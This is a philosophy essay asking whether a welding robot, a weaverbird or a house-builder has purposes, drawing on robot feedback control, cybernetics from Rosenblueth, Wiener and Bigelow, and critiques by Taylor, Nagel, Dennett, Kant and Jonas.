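# Does a welding robot or a nest-building bird have a purpose? Purposive behaviour, self-consciousness and having projects

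## The robot, the bird and the builder: what the question asks

Purposive behaviour is behaviour for the sake of an end. People explain much of what they see this way, as when they say that a cat scratches at the door to get out, a sprinkler comes on to keep the lawn green, or a neighbour digs up a lawn to plant potatoes. Philosophers of action and of mind disagree about what something must be like for such an explanation to be literally true of it. Some require very little, while others hold that only a self-conscious being has purposes in the full sense, or at least that only such a being has projects.

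Three cases illustrate the disagreement. A robot arm in a factory welds two steel parts together along the line where they meet. A male baya weaver, a sparrow-sized bird, weaves strips of leaf into a hanging nest in southern India. A woman builds a house. An onlooker could describe all three in the same words: each puts material together, step by step, in an order that makes sense only in view of the finished thing. Whether those words mean the same thing in each case depends partly on what goes on inside the robot, the bird and the woman. The robot's inner workings are the easiest to examine.

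### How a welding robot works

A welding robot is usually an arm with six joints, three in the lower arm and three in the wrist, which let it move a torch into any position needed for three-dimensional welding. The car industry uses these robots most, according to *Robotic arc welding*, an overview by TWI, a British welding research organisation.

Somebody has to give the arm its path. *Robotic arc welding sensors and programming in industrial applications* (Kah, Shrestha and colleagues, 2015) describes the conventional method, in which an operator uses a teach pendant, a hand-held box with control keys, to move the torch from one position to the next along the joint. The controller (the computer that runs the arm) records the positions in order and repeats them on each part in production. On a few early robots, the operator pushed the torch through the motions by hand. With offline programming,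 a programmer works out the path on a computer from three-dimensional models of the workpiece, the robot and the clamps. MARWIN, a European project begun in 2011, went further and used software to calculate the path from the design drawing and pick the weld settings from a database. A user still specified the task and confirmed or changed what the software proposed.

A robot's recorded path specifies the angle of each joint at each moment, but its motors take commands in terms of torque, or turning force. *Linear control of manipulators*, a robotics textbook chapter, describes how a controller converts one into the other. A sensor on each joint measures the actual angle. The controller subtracts this from the specified angle to get the error, *e*, and then computes a torque that tends to shrink the error. The sensors are needed in practice because no mathematical model of the arm is exact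 and something always disturbs the arm, so torques calculated in advance from a model alone fail.

According to *Nonlinear control of manipulators*, a companion chapter, most industrial robots use a simple rule and apply it to each joint separately. Leaving out a term that many controllers set to zero, the rule is:

torque = *a* × *e* + *b* × (rate at which *e* is changing) + *c* × (running total of *e* over time)

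Here *a*, *b* and *c* are constants that an engineer chooses. Suppose the path requires the joint to be at 40 degrees and the sensor reads 39.5. The first term pushes the joint forward to close the half-degree error, with less force as the gap shrinks. The middle term damps the motion so that the joint does not swing past 40 and back. The last term corrects a small error that persists, for instance because a heavy torch makes the arm sag. The running total of the error grows until the motor pushes hard enough to lift the arm. This kind of control, which uses the measured distance from a goal state to reduce that distance, is called negative feedback.

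So even the simplest welding robot corrects errors, but only in the position of its own joints, not in the weld. If a clamp slips and the steel shifts three millimetres to the left, every joint still reaches its commanded angle with almost no error, and the torch lays the metal beside the seam. This is a practical problem in factories. Kah and colleagues explain that robotic welding needs a gap between the parts that varies by no more than about 0.5 to 1 millimetre, while real parts are badly cut or badly fitted, and warp in the heat of the weld. A robot that only replays its path cannot adapt to any of this, and someone must teach it again if the part's dimensions change.

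Robots of this kind are still the most common. Wang (2024), in *The active visual sensing methods for robotic welding*, classifies most welding robots in use as teach-and-playback. *Robust Monitoring of Arc Welding Processes* (2026) reports that most do repetitive jobs, such as spot welding (joining sheets at separate points), with fixed settings and predefined paths. *Location-Independent Robot-Assisted Finishing Using Digital Twins and Extended Reality* (2026) notes that the teach pendant has been the standard tool for decades.

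Some welding robots sense the seam, the line along which the parts meet. One method uses the welding arc as the sensor. As the torch advances, it weaves from side to side across the groove. Near a sloping wall of the groove, the gap between torch and metal narrows, the electrical resistance falls and the current rises. If the current rises higher on the left than on the right, the torch has strayed left, and the controller shifts the path back. The average current over both sides gives the torch's height. The Japanese robot maker FANUC uses this method in its *Through Arc Seam Tracking* product to keep the weld in the centre of the joint when a part is warped or out of place. The method does not work on thin sheet. It also cannot find where the weld should start, because there is no signal until the arc is burning, so manufacturers such as Doosan Robotics use the tip of the welding wire as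 a touch probe to locate the part beforehand.

The other common method is optical. A laser projects a line of light across the joint a little ahead of the torch, and a camera records it. The line bends where the joint dips, and software uses the bend to compute where the torch should pass. Wang points out that glare and spatter spoil the image if the line is too close to the torch, but if it is too far ahead, the measurement is useless because the metal keeps moving in the heat before the torch arrives.

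Sensing can also change the welding settings, not just the path. In one system that Kah and colleagues report, the software measures the cross-section of the groove and looks up the settings in a table, which gives 340 amperes and about 82 centimetres of wire a minute for a groove of 10 square millimetres, and 360 amperes and about 143 centimetres for one of 50. The robot therefore responds to the state of the joint as well as that of its own arm. But people drew up the table and decided that the weld should go in the centre of the joint.

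### The bird and the builder

A weaverbird builds its nest without an operator guiding it. It has to choose a site, gather suitable material and put it together, and *Bird nest building*, a review of research, treats each of these as a task that builders may do more or less proficiently. *The first complete mitochondrial genome sequence of the common Baya weaverbird* reports that Baya weavers in southern India build in thorny bushes and on the fronds of palmyra and coconut palms, and that the males spend much time and energy on building because their mating success depends on the quality of the nest. The nest is an enclosed, tightly woven chamber with a tunnel hanging from the entrance. *Convergent evolution of elaborate nests as structural defences in birds* reports that in a related species, the village weaver, males hang upside down from their nests in display while females seem to inspect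 how neat the work is.

It is uncertain how much of this a bird has to learn. Naturalists long thought nest building was inflexible and largely inherited. Cognition in the Wild's *Nest construction*, a page by a research group at the University of St Andrews, proposes that learning and memory play a larger part than that, and the few existing measurements do show weavers becoming more dexterous as they handle material. *Bird nest building* leaves open how a bird that has never built a nest knows what to build. Researchers can read the robot's path from its controller's memory, but they cannot yet do the equivalent for a weaver and have to infer what it is aiming at, if anything, from experiments on nests.

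The woman building a house can tell us why she is doing what she does. If we ask why she is digging a trench, she will answer that it is for the foundations, and if we ask why she wants foundations there, she may say that the kitchen ought to get the morning sun. The parts of her plan depend on one another, since the walls must go up before the roof and the roof must be on before winter. When the money runs short, she drops the upper floor. She could also sell the plot and go back to renting, and then the house would remain unbuilt because she had given it up, not because she had been prevented from building it. If she has hired a bricklayer, he is working for an end of hers and also for ends of his own, such as his wages, so doing what serves someone else is compatible with having purposes oneself.

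### Four things that "it has a purpose" can mean

In the loosest sense, a thing has a purpose if it *serves a purpose*, meaning that it is useful for an end that someone else has. A stone from the beach serves a purpose when it props open a kitchen door. The stone itself has not changed since it lay on the sand. The purpose belongs to the household that wants the door open, and if they stop wanting that, the stone no longer serves one.

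*Goal-directed behaviour* is behaviour that adjusts to obstacles and errors so as to reach a particular outcome. For example, when a car with cruise control starts to slow on a hill, the system opens the throttle and brings the car back to the speed the driver set. One might think that having a goal also requires a goal representation, an inner state that stands for the outcome and guides behaviour before the outcome exists. Whether the speed setting qualifies depends on what we take "stands for" to mean.

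A thing has *a purpose of its own* when the goal it pursues belongs to it and not only to its maker or user. A guide dog that steers its owner round a lamp post is doing what its owner and trainers want. If it then smells a dropped sandwich and pulls toward the gutter, it is doing something nobody asked it to do. Most people would readily say that the dog wants the sandwich for itself. But it is hard to say what "for itself" means here, since breeding and natural selection helped shape the dog's appetites, just as the trainers helped shape its manners.

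A *project* requires much more. It is an end that one takes up as one's own, pursues over time through sub-plans, and can revise or give up. Someone who decides to learn Portuguese before moving to Lisbon has a project. She enrols in an evening class, buys a grammar, puts off the subjunctive until spring, and may eventually settle for learning enough to order lunch. Building the house is a project too. A sneeze or a flinch is certainly not, and neither is reaching for a glass of water, although the reaching is goal-directed and the thirst is one's own. A fuller account of projects would have to explain what taking up an end as one's own adds, and whether it requires self-consciousness.

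### Three grades of self-awareness

"Self-consciousness", like "purpose", has more than one meaning. The least demanding is *minimal self-awareness*, which is registering one's own body and actions as one's own without thinking about oneself. For example, a tall man absorbed in a conversation about football may duck under a beam, taking account of his height and where his head is going while still thinking about football.

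*Temporal self-awareness* is awareness of oneself as a being with a past and a future. A commuter shows it when she remembers how hungry she was on yesterday's late train and packs a sandwich for this evening's. She is not hungry yet, but she understands that she herself will be. She can do this without weighing up her character or her reasons.

*Reflective self-consciousness* is the ability to think of oneself as oneself and to consider one's own aims and reasons. A law student exercises it when she asks whether she wants to be a lawyer or has only been carrying out her father's wish. Thinking of oneself as oneself is more than thinking about someone who happens to be oneself. For example, a shopper might see a man with an open rucksack on a security screen and think that the man ought to be more careful, then realise that he is that man. He was thinking about himself from the start, but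 he thought of himself *as* himself only when he realised this, and only then did he reach for the zip.

These grades do not correspond one to one with the meanings of "purpose". Philosophers disagree about which grade, if any, each kind of purpose requires.

### Where the disagreement lies

The sentence "the robot has a purpose" is plainly true if it means that the robot serves one. The manufacturer wants joined steel, and the robot is useful for joining it. This would be just as true of a robot that had no joint sensors and welded by luck.

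If the sentence means that the robot shows goal-directed behaviour, the answer depends on which outcome is meant. The playback robot corrects deviations from a commanded joint angle, but it does not adjust its movements to produce a sound weld. The seam-tracking robot does correct for the position of the seam. Whether either robot thereby aims at anything is disputed. If the sentence means that the robot has a purpose of its own, the dispute is stronger, because operators and engineers supplied all its goals. But the origin of a goal may not settle whose it is, since people get many of their goals from parents and employers. It would be odd to say that a playback robot has a project. The interesting disagreement is about what it lacks, which might be a longer plan, a stake in the result, or the capacity to ask itself whether to go on.

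The word "purpose" is ambiguous when applied to the bird, too. *Ecological Factors Influencing Nest‐Site Selection and Colony Size in Village Weavers* gives the primary purpose of nests as shelter, the safety of offspring and success in reproduction. This is ordinary biological usage, and it describes what nests do for the animals that build them. It resembles talk of serving someone's purpose, except that natural selection is not an agent and has no ends. It leaves open whether a weaver has chicks in mind, or a finished nest, or only the next strip of leaf. Engineers can use words even more loosely. Wang writes that visual sensing lets a welding robot "self-learn and think", where the machinery is a camera, a laser line and a program that finds the bend in the line. Such phrases are harmless in a review of welding sensors, but they cause trouble in an argument about purpose, because a listener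 may accept the sentence in one sense and then find it used against him in another.

People can talk past each other about the self in the same way. Suppose one person says that birds have no purposes because they are not self-conscious. Another replies that a bird threading a strip through a loop must register where its own beak is. The first probably meant reflective self-consciousness, while the second described something closer to minimal self-awareness, so they have not yet disagreed. The robot is a further complication because its joint sensors measure the posture of its arm many times a second. It is debatable whether this amounts to registering a body as its own or only produces numbers in a controller.

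Views differ on what it takes to have a purpose. One is that feedback is enough, so a thing has a purpose if it uses its measured distance from a goal to get closer to it. Another is that the goal must matter to whatever pursues it, so only living beings, or at least beings with needs that can go unmet, have purposes of their own. A more demanding view is that only beings with reflective self-consciousness, who can know what they are doing and consider why, can act for a purpose. A fourth is that acting for a goal already involves minimal self-awareness, so any creature that really acts for goals is aware of itself to that extent, even if it cannot think about itself.

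## The view that feedback control is enough for purpose

The least demanding view of purpose came out of engineering during the Second World War. The mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, a device that would forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, writes that the project failed but led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as behaviour that narrows the gap between the current state and an intended one. Wiener, Bigelow and the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth extended this idea to animals and people in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

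### The classification of 1943

Rosenblueth and colleagues consider how an object changes its surroundings and how outside events change it, and they ignore its materials and the arrangement of its parts. They define behaviour as any change of a thing in relation to its surroundings, and then narrow this broad category in steps.

Behaviour is active if the object itself supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone behaves passively. So does a soaring bird, because it only controls energy that comes from the air.

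"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches a definite correlation, in time or space, with another object or event, as when a torpedo hits a ship. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow admitted that "may be interpreted" is vague, but they thought voluntary action made the concept of purpose unavoidable. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses the goal of bringing it to her mouth, not a sequence of muscle contractions, and the movements follow automatically. They regarded this as a physiological fact. But they also said that the concept of purpose rests on our *awareness* of voluntary activity, which is an odd foundation for a method that examines only external behaviour.

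Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow denied that all machines are purposeful. Engineers design a roulette wheel to favour no outcome. A clock serves a purpose and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move towards a final condition. A gun also serves a purpose, but people can fire it at random, and aiming at a target is not part of how it works. They called machines such as a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism "intrinsically purposeful". This means only that pursuing a target is part of how the torpedo works. It does not settle whether the goal is the torpedo's own. The philosopher Hans Jonas later objected that when a torpedo misses, the goal it fails to reach is its designer's.

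Purposeful behaviour can occur with or without negative feedback. Without feedback, no signal from the goal changes the behaviour once it has started. A snake, for example, strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement. The paper reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that uses feedback. Scientists distrusted the word because it suggested that future events could cause present ones, but this kind of teleology does not require that. A torpedo's rudder responds to an error that exists now, not to the torpedo's later collision with a ship.

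Feedback behaviour can also be predictive. An amoeba follows a source without predicting where it will go, but a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be, which the paper calls first-order prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. Rosenblueth and colleagues thought it likely that rats and dogs could not manage third- or fourth-order prediction, and that this might be part of what separates people from other mammals. On this account, the woman building a house differs from the cat in how much she can predict, and self-consciousness plays no part in the classification.

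### Whether purpose requires feedback

Rosenblueth and colleagues also wrote that "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", because some signal from the goal has to direct the behaviour at some time. This seems to conflict with their own category of purposeful behaviour without feedback. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that they used "feedback" in two senses. The snake sees the frog before it strikes, so a signal from the goal starts the strike, but no signal corrects the strike once it has begun.

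That works for the snake, but not for another of the paper's examples, a machine that someone has set to hit a luminous object although the machine cannot detect light. The only signal from the goal went to the person who aimed the machine.

A taught-path welding robot resembles this machine. The operator saw the seam while teaching the path, but the robot never detects it. The stricter reading, on which purpose requires feedback, fits the paper's own examples of machines better. If behaviour could be purposeful without feedback, we could say that the robot's movements are directed at the seam, but we could say the same of a well-aimed gun, which the paper does not count as purposeful.

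On the stricter reading, the taught-path robot still has a goal, which is to bring each joint to the commanded angle. Its owner would say the goal is to weld the seam, but the feedback corrects only the joint angles, whether or not the torch is over the seam.

### A seam tracker in numbers

A seam-tracking robot gets signals from the seam. Suppose its torch is 4 millimetres to the right of the seam. At each step the controller measures the error, *e*, and moves the torch back by *k* × *e*, where *k* is a constant. This leaves an error of (1 − *k*) × *e*, so after *n* steps the error is 4 × (1 − *k*)ⁿ millimetres. A negative error means that the torch is to the left of the seam.

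| *k* | Error at successive steps (mm) | What the torch does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | stays off the seam, as a taught-path robot's would |
| 0.5 | 4, 2, 1, 0.5 | closes in from one side |
| 1.5 | 4, −2, 1, −0.5 | overshoots but settles |
| 2 | 4, −4, 4, −4 | swings from side to side without end |
| 2.5 | 4, −6, 9, −13.5 | swings wider at every step |

The error shrinks only if *k* lies between 0 and 2. At 2.5, the controller always moves the torch in the right direction, but it overshoots so far that each correction leaves a bigger error than the last.

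Rosenblueth and colleagues recognised the same pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. Such a patient shows nothing unusual at rest, but when he tries to carry a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. According to Nahas, Wiener and Bigelow had noticed that feedback machines could go into uncontrolled oscillation, and Wiener asked Rosenblueth whether any illness had the same effect. Rosenblueth answered at once that doctors knew it as purpose tremor. He and his colleagues therefore proposed that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback involved in purposeful movement.

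This supports the feedback view, because a fact about machines led to a testable hypothesis about the brain. However, it is evidence that people use feedback to carry out their purposes, which is less than the view claims. The patient intends to drink the water however badly his feedback works.

Prediction can remove a lag that feedback alone leaves. Suppose, in the same example, that heat bends the seam a further 1 millimetre away from the torch at each step. With *k* = 0.5, the error falls from 4 millimetres to 3, 2.5 and 2.25, then levels off at 2, so the torch always lags behind the seam, as the amoeba lags behind a moving source. If the controller adds the expected millimetre to each correction, the lag disappears. The cat does something similar when it runs towards where the mouse will be.

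### Taylor's objections and the reply

The American philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the paper's definitions in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He noted that under the paper's definition of behaviour, a still object "behaves" if the things around it move, so a lamp post would be behaving whenever a bus went past. He also pointed out that the paper uses the word "correlation" to define a goal but never defines "correlation" itself. In ordinary usage, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relation, and almost any process ends with its object in some relation to something. For example, a wind-up toy car that rolls across the kitchen and stops against the fridge has reached a definite position in relation to the fridge.

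Nobody thinks the toy was trying to reach the fridge. Taylor suspected that we can identify a lifeless thing's goal only by tacitly relying on human purposes. If he is right, we call the ship the torpedo's goal because we know what navies use torpedoes for.

Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same year, without Bigelow. They argued that a machine's goal can differ from anything its designer intended. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, cites their example of a weapon organised so that it kills innocent people, against its designer's wishes. This is a fair answer to Taylor's suspicion, because if we can discover from a weapon's behaviour that it pursues the wrong targets, we are not just reading the designer's purpose into it. The taught-path robot is another example, since its owner wants good welds but its feedback is directed at joint angles.

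According to Nahas, they also revised their classification to allow for passive purposeful behaviour, and gave a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel as examples. This made it harder to say what has no purpose. If a needle that swings back to north is purposeful, it is unclear why a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl is not.

Rosenblueth and Wiener also complained that Taylor had criticised their account of purpose without giving his own. Taylor accepted this in a rejoinder and proposed that purposeful behaviour comes from a desire for something together with a belief that the behaviour will help to bring it about. He held that neither has to be conscious. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he never thought about the chair. Taylor also repeated his earlier objection that one can plausibly present whatever state a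 process ends in as its goal. He added that people do not have to watch their own behaviour to find out what they are trying to do, so observation could at most be how we learn about the purposes of others.

The two sides agreed on how a torpedo steers but disagreed over whether correcting an error is enough for having a purpose. Wimsatt (1970) observed in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'* that critics such as Taylor accepted the concept of feedback itself, and mainly objected to studying objects only from the outside and to calling the result "teleological".

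### Goals that are not there

In 1959 the philosopher Israel Scheffler raised a difficulty for the idea that purposive behaviour is guided by signals from the goal. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, illustrate it with the search for the Holy Grail and for the philosopher's stone, the substance that alchemists hoped would turn base metals into gold. An alchemist who spends thirty years looking for the stone has a purpose, but the stone doesn't exist, so no signal from it can have guided him. A man who searches his coat for keys that he left at the office also has a purpose. He uses feedback to move his hands from pocket to pocket, but none of it comes from the keys.

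Scheffler later added the case of a cat crouching in front of a mousehole from which nothing emerges. Most of us would say the cat is after a mouse, but its behaviour is just as compatible with waiting for a bird, and no chase takes place to settle the matter. Tugby calls this the problem of failure. Observers can tell what a thing aims at when it regularly succeeds, but plenty of behaviour is directed at goals that are rarely or never reached. The seam tracker with *k* = 2.5 is another example, since its torch moves further and further from the only goal we would want to ascribe to it.

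### Persistence and plasticity

Later defenders of the view placed less weight on signals from the goal and more on patterns of behaviour. In 1953 the British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite stressed *plasticity*, a system's ability to reach the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes. The American philosopher Ernest Nagel combined this with *persistence*, the ability to stay on course for the outcome by compensating for disturbances within a certain range. Lee and McShea's example is a homing torpedo that can find its target ship from the south or the west. If the noise of passing whales draws it off course, it turns back towards the ship once they have gone.

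These conditions deal with much of Taylor's objection about end states. If we turn the toy car round, it rolls away from the fridge and doesn't correct its course, so stopping at the fridge was not its goal. The taught-path robot corrects errors in its joint angles but not in its position relative to the seam, so it passes a similar test for the angles and fails it for the seam.

The marble is still a problem because it seems both plastic and persistent, returning to the bottom of the bowl from any side and after any small push. Nagel answered that a goal-directed system needs several parts that respond to one another. When the ship moves, the sound reaching the torpedo changes, and the torpedo's parts work together to turn the rudder. The marble has no such mechanism. Nagel also added a condition meant to exclude the results of simple physical laws, but Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions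 in Biology*, finds this condition somewhat obscure. If Nagel's conditions work, they also exclude the compass needle, reversing Rosenblueth and Wiener's concession about it.

A defender can deal with Scheffler's cat by appealing to what *would* happen. The cat is after a mouse, even if there is none, because if one came out, the cat would chase it and keep adjusting to its movements until it caught it. The same reply works for the man without his keys, who would stop searching if he felt them in a pocket.

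Tugby argues that such conditionals give wrong answers. Suppose the cat's owner would put down a plate of salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would turn to the salmon and the mouse would escape, even though the cat had been waiting for a mouse. The conditionals can also yield too many goals. The cat would go for a bowl of cream if one appeared, but it was not crouching there for cream. It doesn't help to add that the cat would catch the mouse *unless some obstacle intervened*, because nobody can list every possible obstacle. If "obstacle" means anything that prevents the catch, the claim becomes the empty one that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it.

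The alchemist is an even harder case, because it may be impossible for him to find the stone. Lee and McShea report the philosopher Douglas Ehring's objection that Nagel's account cannot handle impossible goals, since it requires a system to be able to adjust itself to reach the goal. One possible reply is that an inner representation of the goal fixes what the goal is, even if nothing ever matches it. That suits the alchemist, who can think about the stone. But Tugby doubts that simple goal-directed systems literally contain representations, and requiring them means abandoning the claim that feedback is enough.

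Feedback may be only part of what makes behaviour purposeful. The biologist Ernst Mayr, whose views Okasha discusses, held that feedback makes a goal-directed process more precise, but that the essential thing is an inner program that starts the process. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, likewise treat compensating for disturbances as one of three requirements. The others are starting an action in relation to a goal and ending it appropriately, for instance by recognising success or abandoning the attempt. A seam tracker is good at compensating but does much less well on the other two, because its program and its operator determine when the weld begins and ends.

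Lee and McShea measure persistence and plasticity instead of looking for a definition. Persistence is how much more often than chance a thing moves towards the goal, and plasticity is how much longer its path is than a direct one. They applied the measures to bacteria swimming towards a chemical and to a person following a source of heat. The results led them to treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree, with at least two partly independent components. With these measures, we can compare a robot with a bird without deciding where purpose begins. But someone has to specify the goal first, so we cannot use the measures to find out whether the cat wants a mouse or cream.

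### Purpose as a useful interpretation

Nagel and his successors tried to replace "may be interpreted" with facts about the system. Beginning in the 1970s, the American philosopher Daniel Dennett instead developed the idea of interpretation itself. We take what he called the *intentional stance* towards something when we predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, and we expect it to act to get what it wants. Chess players do this with a computer opponent. They can predict that it will not leave its queen where a pawn can take it, even though they could not predict its next move from its circuits.

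For Dennett, if this method predicts a thing's behaviour reliably and in detail, then the thing really does have beliefs and desires, and no further inner fact is needed. He counted even a thermostat as a very simple case. This does not make purposes arbitrary, because an interpretation can fail to predict what a thing does. An interpretation can also be unnecessary. Anyone who has the taught-path robot's list of positions can already predict its movements without supposing that it wants to reach them. We have no such list for a cat, so knowing that it wants the mouse helps a great deal in predicting what it will do.

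Dennett's approach handles missing goals better than persistence and plasticity do. We can ascribe to the alchemist a desire for the stone and a belief that he might make it, and neither requires the stone to exist. We can also explain why the cat is after a mouse and not cream, since a cat that wanted cream would have no reason to sit by a mousehole. Dennett can accept Taylor's definition of purpose in terms of belief and desire while denying that they are anything more than what successful interpretation reveals.

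The difficulty is that the most successful interpretation may be absurd. *Goal-directedness*, an essay on how to rank explanations by their accuracy, power and simplicity, describes a wasp that enters a trap baited with sugar. The hypothesis that the wasp wants sugar predicts its behaviour fairly well, but the hypothesis that it wants to be in the trap scores better. A defender can reply that we should look at more of the wasp's life, since wasps also visit jam jars and fallen plums and do not seek out empty traps. This is sensible, but it means that one stretch of behaviour is seldom enough to show what a thing is aiming at.

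Okasha raises another worry, about biology in general, that people may project goals onto nature instead of finding them there. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* contrasts the intentional stance with an approach that examines how an agent represents its goal and uses that representation. Researchers trying to measure language models' goals must also choose between these approaches.

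### What the view implies for the robot and the bird

If feedback is enough, both welding robots have purposes. The taught-path robot's purpose is to bring its joints to the taught angles. The seam tracker has the further goal of keeping its torch over the seam, or perhaps a narrower one. Yin's *Restoring Purpose in Behavior* defends a feedback theory of animal behaviour and argues that organisms control their own perceptual inputs. Applied to a robot that steers by the welding arc, this means that the robot controls the balance of current between left and right. If something other than the groove made the current rise on the left, the controller would still shift the path and take the torch off the seam.

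Neither robot has a sound weld as its goal. Even the system that measures the groove and looks up the current in a table does not examine the finished weld and correct for its faults.

A weaverbird has purposes in the same sense, and presumably many more of them. To find out whether a finished nest is one of them, we would have to see what the bird corrects for. If someone cut a hole in a half-built wall, the bird might repair it, or it might carry on with the next strip of leaf. Knowing what nests are good for would not settle the question. Okasha discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which plankton swim up and down during the day to keep the light around them roughly constant. Experimenters can establish that goal with artificial lamps, but the behaviour evolved because of a different benefit. Wright took this to be a steady oxygen supply, while Okasha thinks it is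 more likely to be the avoidance of predators.

On this view, the bird's purposes differ from the robot's in number and flexibility but not in kind, and neither needs self-consciousness to have them. It makes no difference that a male weaverbird can lose his chance to mate if his nest is ruined, while a ruined weld does not harm the robot.

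## The view that a purpose must matter to the one who has it

Many philosophers think a weaverbird has purposes of its own because it needs things for itself. If it finds no food, it goes hungry and eventually dies. A welding robot has no such needs, so they conclude that it has only its maker's purposes. On this view, a creature can have purposes without being self-conscious.

This is close to common sense, but it is hard to say what counts as needing something, since even a robot needs electricity and grease. The usual answer goes back to Immanuel Kant's comparison of organisms with watches.

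### Kant's tree and watch

Kant compared organisms with artefacts in the *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790). As Nahas explains, he thought them alike in that both have an intricate order that matter seems very unlikely to fall into by itself. In a watch, each part is there for the sake of the others. The spring turns the wheels and the wheels turn the hands. But no wheel makes another wheel, a watch does not regrow a broken tooth, and watches do not produce more watches. A watchmaker makes the parts, repairs them and builds new watches, guided by an idea of the finished watch.

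Without a maker, a tree produces other trees of its species and grows by turning water, air and minerals into more tree. Its parts also sustain one another, since the tree makes its leaves and would die if it kept losing them. Kant therefore called an organism a natural purpose, meaning something that is both cause and effect of itself.

By this test a welding robot is like the watch. Its motors, sensors and controller work together, but none of them makes or repairs another. Feedback lets the robot correct the angle of a joint but not repair a crack in it, and a technician replaces the gearbox when it wears out.

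Kant held that we cannot make sense of organisms without regarding them as purposes, but also that we should look for mechanical explanations of everything in nature. He reconciled these principles by treating both as rules for investigating nature, not as descriptions of it. So, unlike many people who have borrowed from him, he did not claim to know that trees really have purposes. And the fact that a tree's parts produce one another does not imply that anything matters to the tree. The philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993) went further than Kant on both points.

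### Jonas on the clock and the torpedo

Jonas was born in Germany and studied under Martin Heidegger. While serving as a soldier in the Second World War, he sketched his ideas about life in letters to his wife. One of them, in *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*, describes life as an organising form "which has itself for a goal". He published the essay *A Critique of Cybernetics* in 1953 and later included it in his book *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966).

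The essay attacks the 1943 definition of purposeful behaviour. Jonas thought that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had confused serving a purpose with having one. They had counted the torpedo as purposeful but not the clock. If we distinguish serving a purpose from having one, the clock and the torpedo belong in the same category. The clock serves people who want to know the time, and the torpedo serves people who want to sink a ship. The torpedo's run has an end point and the clock's does not, but neither machine has a stake in what happens.

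Jonas supported this with a thought experiment in which a human pilot steers a torpedo towards a ship. The purpose is the pilot's, and nobody would ascribe it to the rudder. Engineers then replace the pilot with a regulator that connects the torpedo's sensors to its rudder. Jonas argued that the regulator cannot have taken over the purpose, because it is one more mechanical part and runs down like the rest. It would also be strange if the purpose had passed to the torpedo as a whole, which is still an instrument, as it was when the pilot steered it. If the torpedo misses the ship, it misses "our goal". Nothing has gone wrong for the torpedo itself, which would have been destroyed if it had hit the ship.

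Rosenblueth and Wiener's example of a weapon that kills innocent people against its designer's wishes seems to count against this. Its goal can hardly be "ours", because nobody wants it. Jonas could reply that the weapon's behaviour has a direction, but that the weapon gains nothing by hitting these people and loses nothing by missing them. Whether this reply works depends on whether a thing can have a goal without gaining by reaching it or losing by missing it. Defenders of feedback see no reason why it can't, but in Jonas's view they have then described only steering and left out purpose.

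### What the animal has that the torpedo lacks

In the second half of the essay, Jonas sets out his own view. A feedback machine has a part that senses and a part that moves. An animal has these too, but its appetites and fears connect what it senses to what it does. Di Paolo writes in a review of the book, *“The Phenomenon of Life”, by Hans Jonas*, that perception and movement bridge the distance in space between a need and its satisfaction, while emotion bridges the interval in time. A hawk has to keep wanting the vole it has seen until it gets there. Jonas thought that hunger, fear and the other emotions turn things in an animal's surroundings into goals.

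Jonas traced the emotions back to metabolism, the continuous exchange of matter with the surroundings by which an organism renews itself. Plants and bacteria have it too. *Hans Jonas’ Philosophy of the Organism* (2013) explains why he rejected the comparison between metabolism and burning fuel. Fuel passes through an engine and leaves it as it was, apart from some wear, whereas an animal's food becomes part of the animal. The seeds that a weaverbird eats turn into muscle and feathers, while electricity passes through a welding robot's motors much as fuel passes through an engine.

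Jonas concluded from this that an organism does not keep its identity in the way a stone does. A stone is the same stone as long as it consists of the same matter. An organism stays the same only by replacing its matter, so what lasts is a form that the organism itself has to maintain. It doesn't depend on any particular matter, but it always needs more, and it ceases to exist if the exchange stops. This is why he thought its own continuation is at stake for it in a way that a stone's is not.

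On this account, an organism's basic goal is to keep this process going. Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, point out that this goal cannot be an end state, since the end state of a life is death. This is a problem for the 1943 classification, which excluded the clock because it has no final condition. Staying alive has no final condition either, yet it is about as plausible a purpose as one could find.

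Jonas called an organism's relation to its own life *concern*, and he thought that even a single cell has it. Hverven and Netland explain that in the tradition Jonas came from, concern is a practical involvement with things that usually precedes reflection and need not be conscious. In Jonas's account, reflective self-consciousness comes much later, so birds had purposes before anything in nature could think about its own purposes. Human beings form an image of themselves and treat their lives as something to shape, so they can succeed and fail in ways that a bird cannot.

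### Whether Jonas projects concern onto organisms

Jonas argued that we can know a cell is concerned about something only because we are alive ourselves, since "life can be known only by life". He asked readers to imagine a god who knows the world only as a mathematician would, as matter in motion. This god could follow every particle through an amoeba and still miss that the amoeba is an individual keeping itself going. On Jonas's view, we recognise this because we are living bodies and know from our own experience what it is like to need things.

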